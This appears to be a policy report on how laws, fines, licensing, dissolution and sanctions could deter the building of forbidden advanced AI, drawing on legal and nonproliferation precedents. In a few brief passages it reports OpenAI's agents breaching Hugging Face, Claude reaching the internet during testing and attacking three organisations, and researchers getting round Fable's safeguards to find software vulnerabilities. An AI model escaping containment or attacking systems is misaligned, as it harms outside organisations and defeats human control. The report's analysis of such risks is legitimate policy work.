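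The biological offences are a closer match, because the same germs can serve medicine or war. Congress dealt with this partly by making the offence depend on purpose, so a scientist may keep a dangerous agent for genuine research but not without a peaceful reason. For smallpox, the most feared agent, Congress wrote a measurable rule. The ban covers any derivative that shares more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, regardless of the owner's purpose. There is no comparable way to measure how closely an AI model resembles superintelligence.

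If a law defines a crime too broadly, prosecutors can apply it to cases it was not meant to cover, as happened with the chemical weapons law. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local assault. A prosecutor who could charge anyone possessing a precursor to superintelligence might be just as tempted to overreach.

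### Hawley's China bill and the gene-edited babies

Senator Josh Hawley took a different approach in January 2025 with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would forbid Americans to carry out AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations, and ban trade in AI technology between the two countries. It relies on the penalties in existing export law, which also go up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. A prosecutor would have to prove where the work happened and who the partners were, but not that the research was dangerous, which makes a case far easier to prove than one that depends on what a model might lead to. However, the bill would punish a harmless joint paper but not stop an American company from building superintelligence in California. Hawley's purpose is to keep China from catching up, so a law like his could intensify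 the AI race.

The best-known example of imprisonment for dangerous research comes from China. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The following year a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one suspended.

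Gene-editing babies was not a specific crime in China at the time, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, which carried a maximum of three years in prison without proof of serious injury to a patient. China then made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and the law took effect in 2021. The case suggests that governments will imprison scientists for taking a risk, even without proof of physical harm. It is weaker evidence that the threat of prison deters scientists. He's team had forged ethics documents, so he knew he was breaking rules, yet he expected acclaim and announced the births himself. After his release in 2022, he returned to gene-editing research.

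Nearly all of He's peers condemned him, and he had no powerful company or ministry behind him. But an AI researcher who broke a ban on superintelligence could have both kinds of backer, as well as colleagues who thought the work heroic.

### Fair notice

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that existing AI already has the precursor traits. The sponsors wrote in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which supports his objection. If the sponsors are right, the bill would make it a crime to develop or possess the leading laboratories' current systems.

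Criminal liability depends heavily on what it means to automate "the process" of AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A prosecutor could call that automation, but a defence lawyer could argue that the process had not been automated because the other 74% of the work was not done that way.

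The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", is no clearer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Most people would call a threefold speed-up great, but not a 30% one.

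In the United States, this is a constitutional problem as well as a drafting problem. Courts there can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. The closest precedent is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for violent crimes, including crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck down the clause containing those words because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. A jury asked whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would have to guess about something that has never existed. The six listed traits are more concrete, and a court might uphold some of them.

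The bill's recklessness standard makes this worse. Courts are more forgiving of a vague law if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was forbidden, because someone who knew that had fair warning. A recklessness standard gives defendants less protection against unfair surprise. Schlangen's objection is strong against the bill as written, but it does not show that banning precursors is unfair in itself. The smallpox law bans a precursor and sets a clear threshold of 85%.

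### Clearer rules and the "skinny bill"

One answer is to punish measurable acts. The lawyer's essay on AGI bans supports this, arguing that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors instead of outcomes. Compute is an obvious measure, despite its weaknesses. Congress could attach the heaviest sentences to the bill's 10^25 threshold and leave the traits to civil regulators.

Criminal penalties could also cover dealings in chips. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* examined a 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that combined permits and hardware monitoring with criminal liability. A critical article in Reason pointed out that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. That rule is clear, but it could make criminals of careless people who have never trained a model. Applying it only above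 a minimum number of chips would exempt most of them. The bill would also have allowed prosecution of agency staff who wilfully refused to do their duties, an unusual attempt to make enforcement more certain.

Measuring abilities is harder. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is the plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it might "imminently" reach that point, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Anthropic's definition is much more precise than "greatly accelerate", but it would still make a poor criminal offence, because METR's range extends both above and below the threshold and a jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

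A regulator could decide whether a model has a forbidden trait before anyone went on trial. American drug law works similarly: officials can add a new substance to the list of banned drugs, which makes it a crime to make or sell it. The Supreme Court upheld a fast-track version of this power in 1991. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could rule that a particular model has a forbidden trait, give its owners a deadline to remove the trait or delete the model, and refer them for prosecution only if they refuse. Companies could also ask for a ruling before they began training. This is the best reply to the fair-notice objection, because the crime would be disobeying a specific order. But a developer would be safe from prosecution until the department noticed the model, and by then the dangerous step might be over.

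Casar has also suggested a narrower law, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines it as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. A ban based on that definition would not affect today's models, but a laboratory could evade it by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. A skinny bill would need a lower limit, such as a cap on the share of research that AI may do under only high-level supervision. Inspectors would then have to check that share, because companies currently measure it themselves.

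### Where jurisdiction ends

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress has done so for atomic and biological weapons, which Americans may not develop anywhere. An AI law could do the same, but authority over people abroad is of little use without custody of them. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. To address this, the sponsors would make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide.

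In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a uranium-enrichment company in the Netherlands to Pakistan, where he became a leading figure in the nuclear weapons programme. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict on a technicality. Khan then sold the technology to other countries. When this became public in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him. A country that wanted superintelligence would have good reason to protect the people building it in the same way.

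### Who is easiest to deter

Unlike Khan, most AI researchers have careers to lose and work for companies whose lawyers will tell them to obey the law. According to GovAI, thousands of people do frontier research, but a law does not have to deter all of them, since a project that loses its few best engineers may stall.

Some evidence suggests that skilled workers respond quickly to the threat of criminal penalties. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days, before anyone had been imprisoned for breaking the rule, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American engineers began leaving Chinese chip companies. The rule covered a specific activity and applied to people who could easily find other work. A ban on large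 training runs could have the same features.

Some researchers might welcome a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Employees with doubts about a project now have to risk their careers to refuse to work on it, but refusing would be the cautious choice if the project were illegal.

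A founder may also break the law out of conscience, accepting a substantial risk of prison in the belief that superintelligence will cure every disease or that a worse person will otherwise build it first. For everyone else, the likelihood of punishment probably matters more than the 20-year maximum, so a 50% chance of four years in prison should deter more people than a 10% chance of 20 years, although the expected sentence is two years in both cases.

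Automation could erode these advantages. If AI systems do most of the research, a project needs fewer people, so fewer can refuse. Smaller projects would also be easier to hide.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders can make punishment more certain because they often know about an offence long before an inspector does. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal training run has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five, it is only about 10%. If rewards and protections raise each person's chance to 5%, those figures rise to about 92% and 23%. The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so a small group chosen for loyalty could be much less likely to report the run than this calculation suggests.

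He Jiankui's case shows the risk of relying on conscience alone. Several foreign scientists, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, knew about his plans or the pregnancy, but none of them went public. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* broke the story.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Fraud against the government is common in health care, and whistleblowers who report it can claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

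A prison sentence produces no money to share, so a reward for reporting an AI crime would have to come from a company fine or a public fund. It would also have to be large. Suppose an engineer owns $20 million of company stock, which would become worthless if the report succeeded. The engineer also expects to lose $3 million in future pay whether or not it succeeds. If the report has a 30% chance of success and the reward is paid only on success, the reward must exceed $30 million: $20 million for the stock, plus $3 million divided by 0.3. If legal protection cuts the career loss to $1 million, about $23 million is enough. Legal protection therefore reduces the reward needed, but it cannot replace rewards for employees with a lot of stock.

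The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would only protect workers from retaliation. Those who lost their jobs for reporting AI dangers or violations could win reinstatement and double back pay. A criminal ban would also need a promise of immunity, because the people who know most about an illegal project have usually worked on it, and few engineers would report one if they expected to go to prison, even with a large reward afterward. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans evade tax, went to prison for his own part in the scheme before he received a $104 million reward.

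Criminal penalties do little against a project that a government runs in secret. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

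## Fines, shutdown and dissolution for firms

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, and a government can punish a company in more ways than it can punish a person. The mildest penalty is a fixed fine, and the harshest is forced dissolution, which ends the company's legal existence. Most AI laws now in force rely on fines.

### Fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, Google's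 parent company, plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, or about $560 million a day.

Small fines can backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Company directors are less free to treat a fine as a price. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors breach their duty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable, and shareholders can sue them. A $1 million fine may therefore restrain a cautious board simply because it makes the conduct illegal, though it would probably do less to restrain a founder who controls the board.

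Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or three weeks of its capital spending. A fine of that size could deter an offence worth $10 billion to the company only if the chance of punishment were above 83%.

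Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was only about 1% of the company's turnover. A fine based on turnover also has little effect on a laboratory with no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only goal is to build superintelligence, raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion without a product. If the AI Act applied to it, its maximum fine would be about 0.05% of that valuation.

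Daily fines grow for as long as the offence continues. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit their most powerful systems to the Department of Energy for testing, and to hand over code and training data on request. Developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That minimum is about 0.2% of what Alphabet plans to spend each day.

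Capital spending is only a rough guide to whether a fine will deter a company, because most of that spending would be legal anyway. It is more useful to compare the fine with what the company earns by continuing to break the law. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so Hawley's minimum fine of $1 million a day would work like a 4% tax on its sales. A court could go well above that minimum. But an earlier bill from Senator Mitt Romney, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, made $1 million a day the maximum, which every leading developer could have afforded.

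Both bills cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so neither would have applied to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it provides for companies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
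| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In committee | Fines of at least $1 million a day, and no deployment without compliance |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Dissolution |

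The audits in Illinois may deter more than a somewhat larger fine would, because they raise the chance that somebody notices a violation.

### Liability for damage

A company that causes harm may also have to compensate its victims, but it cannot pay more than it owns, so any liability beyond that amount does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 paper and called it the judgment-proof problem.

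Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $500 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But a company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Only a company worth more than $500 billion would have a financial reason to take it.

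Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Its owners would therefore have reason to take the precaution, although victims could never collect that much because the shares would collapse. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so a larger disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost about $1.3 trillion, which exceeds Anthropic's valuation.

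Aguirre's proposed strict liability would greatly help victims, because carelessness is hard to prove when even the developers do not fully understand how their models work. Aguirre would also offer safe harbours, which are exemptions from strict liability, to encourage companies to build more limited and controllable systems. But strict liability does not increase the amount a company can pay. Shavell found that it also gives judgment-proof companies too little reason to buy insurance, because much of the cover would protect their victims rather than themselves.

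Governments could make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear power. Operators of large reactors must carry $500 million of cover for each site, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. An insurer that could lose that much has a reason to inspect an AI laboratory and charge it more if it is reckless. But if the insurer cannot tell how careful the laboratory is, compulsory cover could make matters worse, because the insurer would pay for accidents that the laboratory could have prevented.

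Insurers may also refuse to provide cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If the law required insurance to train a frontier model, their refusal would amount to a ban, which some supporters of the law might welcome.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning survivable failures that could have been far worse. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a failure that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a similar failure that costs $100 trillion. The larger failure adds $1 billion to the expected harm, but nobody could collect damages after it. Under Weil's approach, the court would divide that $1 billion by the 10% chance of the smaller failure and add the result, $10 billion, to the damages for the smaller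 failure. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such damages, since it did little harm but involved a loss of control.

Weil's proposal is a clever way to make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while the courts still function. It works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller failure had a 0.1% chance instead of 10%, the punitive damages would be $1 trillion, and the judgment-proof problem would return. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

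American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also suggested in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times the damage.

### Licences and computing power

A regulator that issues licences can act before any damage occurs. Under the licensing system in Romney's bill, a developer would test its model and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department, which would have 90 days to review them. The office could prohibit deployment if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not done enough to reduce. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could request another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited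 model could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would give companies fair notice, but the bill authorised only $50 million for the office, about two hours of Alphabet's capital spending. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes federal charters for advanced systems, is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

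Romney and Hawley both defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it for its own AI research without needing permission to deploy it.

Cutting off computing power would stop work inside the company too. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, and a regulator could order those companies to cut a developer off. Aguirre suggests enforcing limits on computing partly through security features in AI chips, similar to those in phones. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips.

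Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, oppose a related measure, a ban on new American data centres. They argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would move abroad or put their money into better algorithms. They point out that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost around $43,000, while an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train.

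This objection is much weaker against a penalty for a single offender. Better algorithms took about seven years to produce that saving, so a company that lost its chips would fall far behind its rivals long before such improvements made up for the loss. It could still try to move abroad, but it would have trouble rebuilding there if the chipmakers refused to supply it.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

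In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone.

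Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. But Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities.

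On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

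As a penalty, the order was fast and hard to evade. Nobody had to prove a violation in court, and Anthropic complied the same day. Taking a model that earns $27 million a day offline for 19 days would cost about $500 million, compared with $19 million for Hawley's minimum fine over the same period.

The order's legal basis was much shakier. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which it had never applied to an AI model itself, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Commerce official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to,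 S&P Global (2026) reported.

The order also gave other companies little guidance, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The department has regularly used private letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The argument is self-interested, but a rival trying to avoid a similar order would have found it hard to tell what Anthropic had done wrong.

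Even so, other companies seem to have paid attention. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had pressured OpenAI but issued no formal order, so the threat of one may have been enough.

In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that as of October the public still did not know which models it covered. A mandatory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, according to another article in Just Security.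 Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would deter better than private letters, because companies would know in advance what to avoid.

The order controlled who could use the models but did not limit what Anthropic could train next. If a similar order were the only penalty for working on superintelligence, a company could continue the work privately with its American staff.

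### The European investigations

The European Commission has moved more slowly and more openly. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it could open formal investigations in December or January.

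Any fine would probably come long after the violation. The privacy case that led to Meta's €1.2 billion fine took nearly three years, which is a long time in AI development. A company that expects to have superintelligence within three years may not worry much about a fine that arrives afterward.

The Commission may also lack the power to punish these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Stanciuc mentions one way around the exemption, which is to treat the breaches as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will be able to punish a company for selling a risky model but perhaps not for losing control of one in the laboratory.

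### Dissolution

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that built superintelligence could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a technology news site, describes this as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

American courts have been reluctant to dissolve organizations even when the law allows it. In 2020 New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group whose leaders had allegedly misused its money. A judge rejected the attempt in 2022, ruling that the allegations did not justify a "corporate death penalty", but let claims for lesser penalties continue.

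The best-known corporate death was an indirect result of prosecution. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff destroyed documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. The fine was only $500,000, but clients had been leaving since the indictment in March, and federal rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies. Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but the ruling came too late to save the firm.

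Prosecutors became more cautious afterward and increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, a company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and the government drops the charges if the company keeps its promise. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion under such an agreement after admitting failures that let drug cartels launder at least $881 million. The following year Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy.

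That caution may have been excessive. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of its conviction. Andersen was unusual because its business depended on a licence and a reputation for honesty. An AI developer could probably survive a conviction if it kept its chips and customers. Prosecutors therefore have less reason to fear that charging a developer would destroy it, but a conviction alone should also deter the company less.

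Dissolving a laboratory would not necessarily end its work. Many of Andersen's partners and clients moved to rival firms. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. If a court dissolved OpenAI and sold its assets to pay creditors, its staff, chips and model weights could end up with its closest competitor.

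To prevent this, a dissolution order would have to require the firm to delete any forbidden model and bar its staff from continuing the work elsewhere. Ordering deletion has some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from customers' photos without proper consent. Deletion takes away what the offender gained, and it could be ordered without dissolving the company.

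### Stopping the work or fining it

For the most dangerous projects, an order to stop work is likely to deter better than a fine. Its effect doesn't depend on how much the company can pay, and it removes the chance to be first, which is what makes breaking the rules attractive. A fine collected three years later would leave the winner's lead intact. Han and colleagues' race models are consistent with this, since penalties that slowed a reckless developer worked in short races, where losing a round's revenue hardly mattered.

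A mistaken stop order does more harm than a mistaken fine, because a fine falls mainly on the company, while withdrawing a model also hurts its users. Anthropic said it had deployed its withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. A cautious regulator may therefore hesitate to use its strongest power, particularly when evidence is weak. Romney's system of explanations and appeals would reduce the risk of error, but an appeal could take another 90 days.

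Stopping the risky activity would be better than shutting down the whole company. A regulator could pause a training run while it investigates, then let the run continue if it finds nothing wrong. A mistake would then delay the company by weeks rather than close it permanently. Fines would still be useful for offences such as late incident reports, where stopping the work would be disproportionate.

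### Firms that governments depend on

A threat to punish a company is less credible if the government needs that company. Boeing, for example, is one of America's largest defence contractors. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge over its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. In March 2025 the government chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet, and two months later prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments.

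The June order suggests that the American government will act against an AI company it needs, at least for a short time. But the government eased the order after two weeks, and the first to regain access to Mythos included organisations that defend critical infrastructure. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Stratfor argues that limiting American releases threatens to slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Both arguments would be stronger against a year-long shutdown.

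Anthropic also had reasons to give way. Bove notes that it relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a company whose models the government could switch off at any time. The government's leverage may shrink after the share sale, because once millions of people own the stock through their pension funds, a penalty that wipes out the company's value would hurt voters as well as founders.

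Governments may also punish disobedience more readily than recklessness. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Before the June order, Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic specifically. If other companies believe this, they may conclude that good relations with the White House protect them better than careful safety work.

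European regulators depend less on the profits of American AI companies, but they have to consider how the US government will react. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same threat.

Governments will find it easier to punish these companies if they don't lose everything the companies provide. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June order, so most of its customers could keep working. The threat of an order against one model or training run is therefore more credible than a threat to dissolve the company.

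## Sanctions and export controls against nations

No regulator has the authority to fine a government or close its laboratories if it builds forbidden AI or shelters a company that does. Other governments can still use sanctions to weaken its economy, or export controls to deny it the goods it needs.

Trade sanctions stop a country from buying or selling goods. Financial sanctions block loans and payments or freeze money held abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Export controls require sellers to get a licence before shipping particular goods, such as advanced chips, to particular buyers. Members of a treaty can also withdraw its benefits, such as technical help, from a country that breaks it.

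Exclusion from supply chains is broader, because it also covers goods from third countries. In 2020 the US government barred foreign factories that used American chipmaking technology from producing chips for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, without a licence. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 sanctions campaigns from 1914 to 2000. Some had more than one goal or target, which gave 204 results. The book rated each result from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim and how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a complete victory in which sanctions played only a minor part would count as a failure (4 × 2 = 8).

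By this measure, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. They succeeded more often when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner (51%), than when it was to weaken a foreign military (31%) or force another major policy change (30%). Abandoning superintelligence would be a major policy change for any government that wanted it, so 30% is probably the better starting estimate of sanctions' chance of success.

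The successful sanctions cost their targets an average of 3.3% of national income, about twice as much as the failed ones. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between countries on cordial terms but only 19% between antagonists, and most of the successes between antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it.

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) argues that even these figures are far too high. Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. Pape judged that force had settled 18 of the others, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. In the remaining eight, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Pape argued that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, that modern states find substitutes for the goods they lose, and that unpopular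 rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, which is the right test for an alternative to war but too strict for a penalty that governments would combine with other pressure. Still, his findings are a good reason not to expect sanctions alone to stop a determined state.

### Why threats can do better

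Both counts deal almost entirely with imposed sanctions, but a perfect deterrent would never have to be used. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government that would rather give way than suffer sanctions will usually do so once it believes the threat. That leaves mostly stubborn governments to sanction, so studying only imposed sanctions makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

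Drezner tested this on 195 disputes over trade, labour standards and environmental rules, in which American legal procedures had put the threats on record. In 69% of them, the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Its targets made significant concessions in 67% of those cases, compared with 42% of the cases in which it imposed sanctions.

But a country may give up a fishing practice much more readily than a weapons programme. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a broader set of 1,412 cases, about half of them unrelated to trade. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46%) and imposed sanctions in 314 of 845 (37%), so threats still succeeded more often, but by a much smaller margin.

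Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison to AI. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, combined statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way, but the threat has deterred new ones in countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since.

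*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral dissertation, makes an exception for countries that depend on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. It argues that a credible threat can also halt an active programme in such countries, and gives Taiwan as one example.

Sanctions may not deserve all the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics in a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, point out that the Soviet Union was also working against proliferation, and that supplier countries restricted sales of nuclear technology in the same period. This weakens the case for relying on American sanctions alone, but it is encouraging for an AI treaty that has both Chinese support and control over chips.

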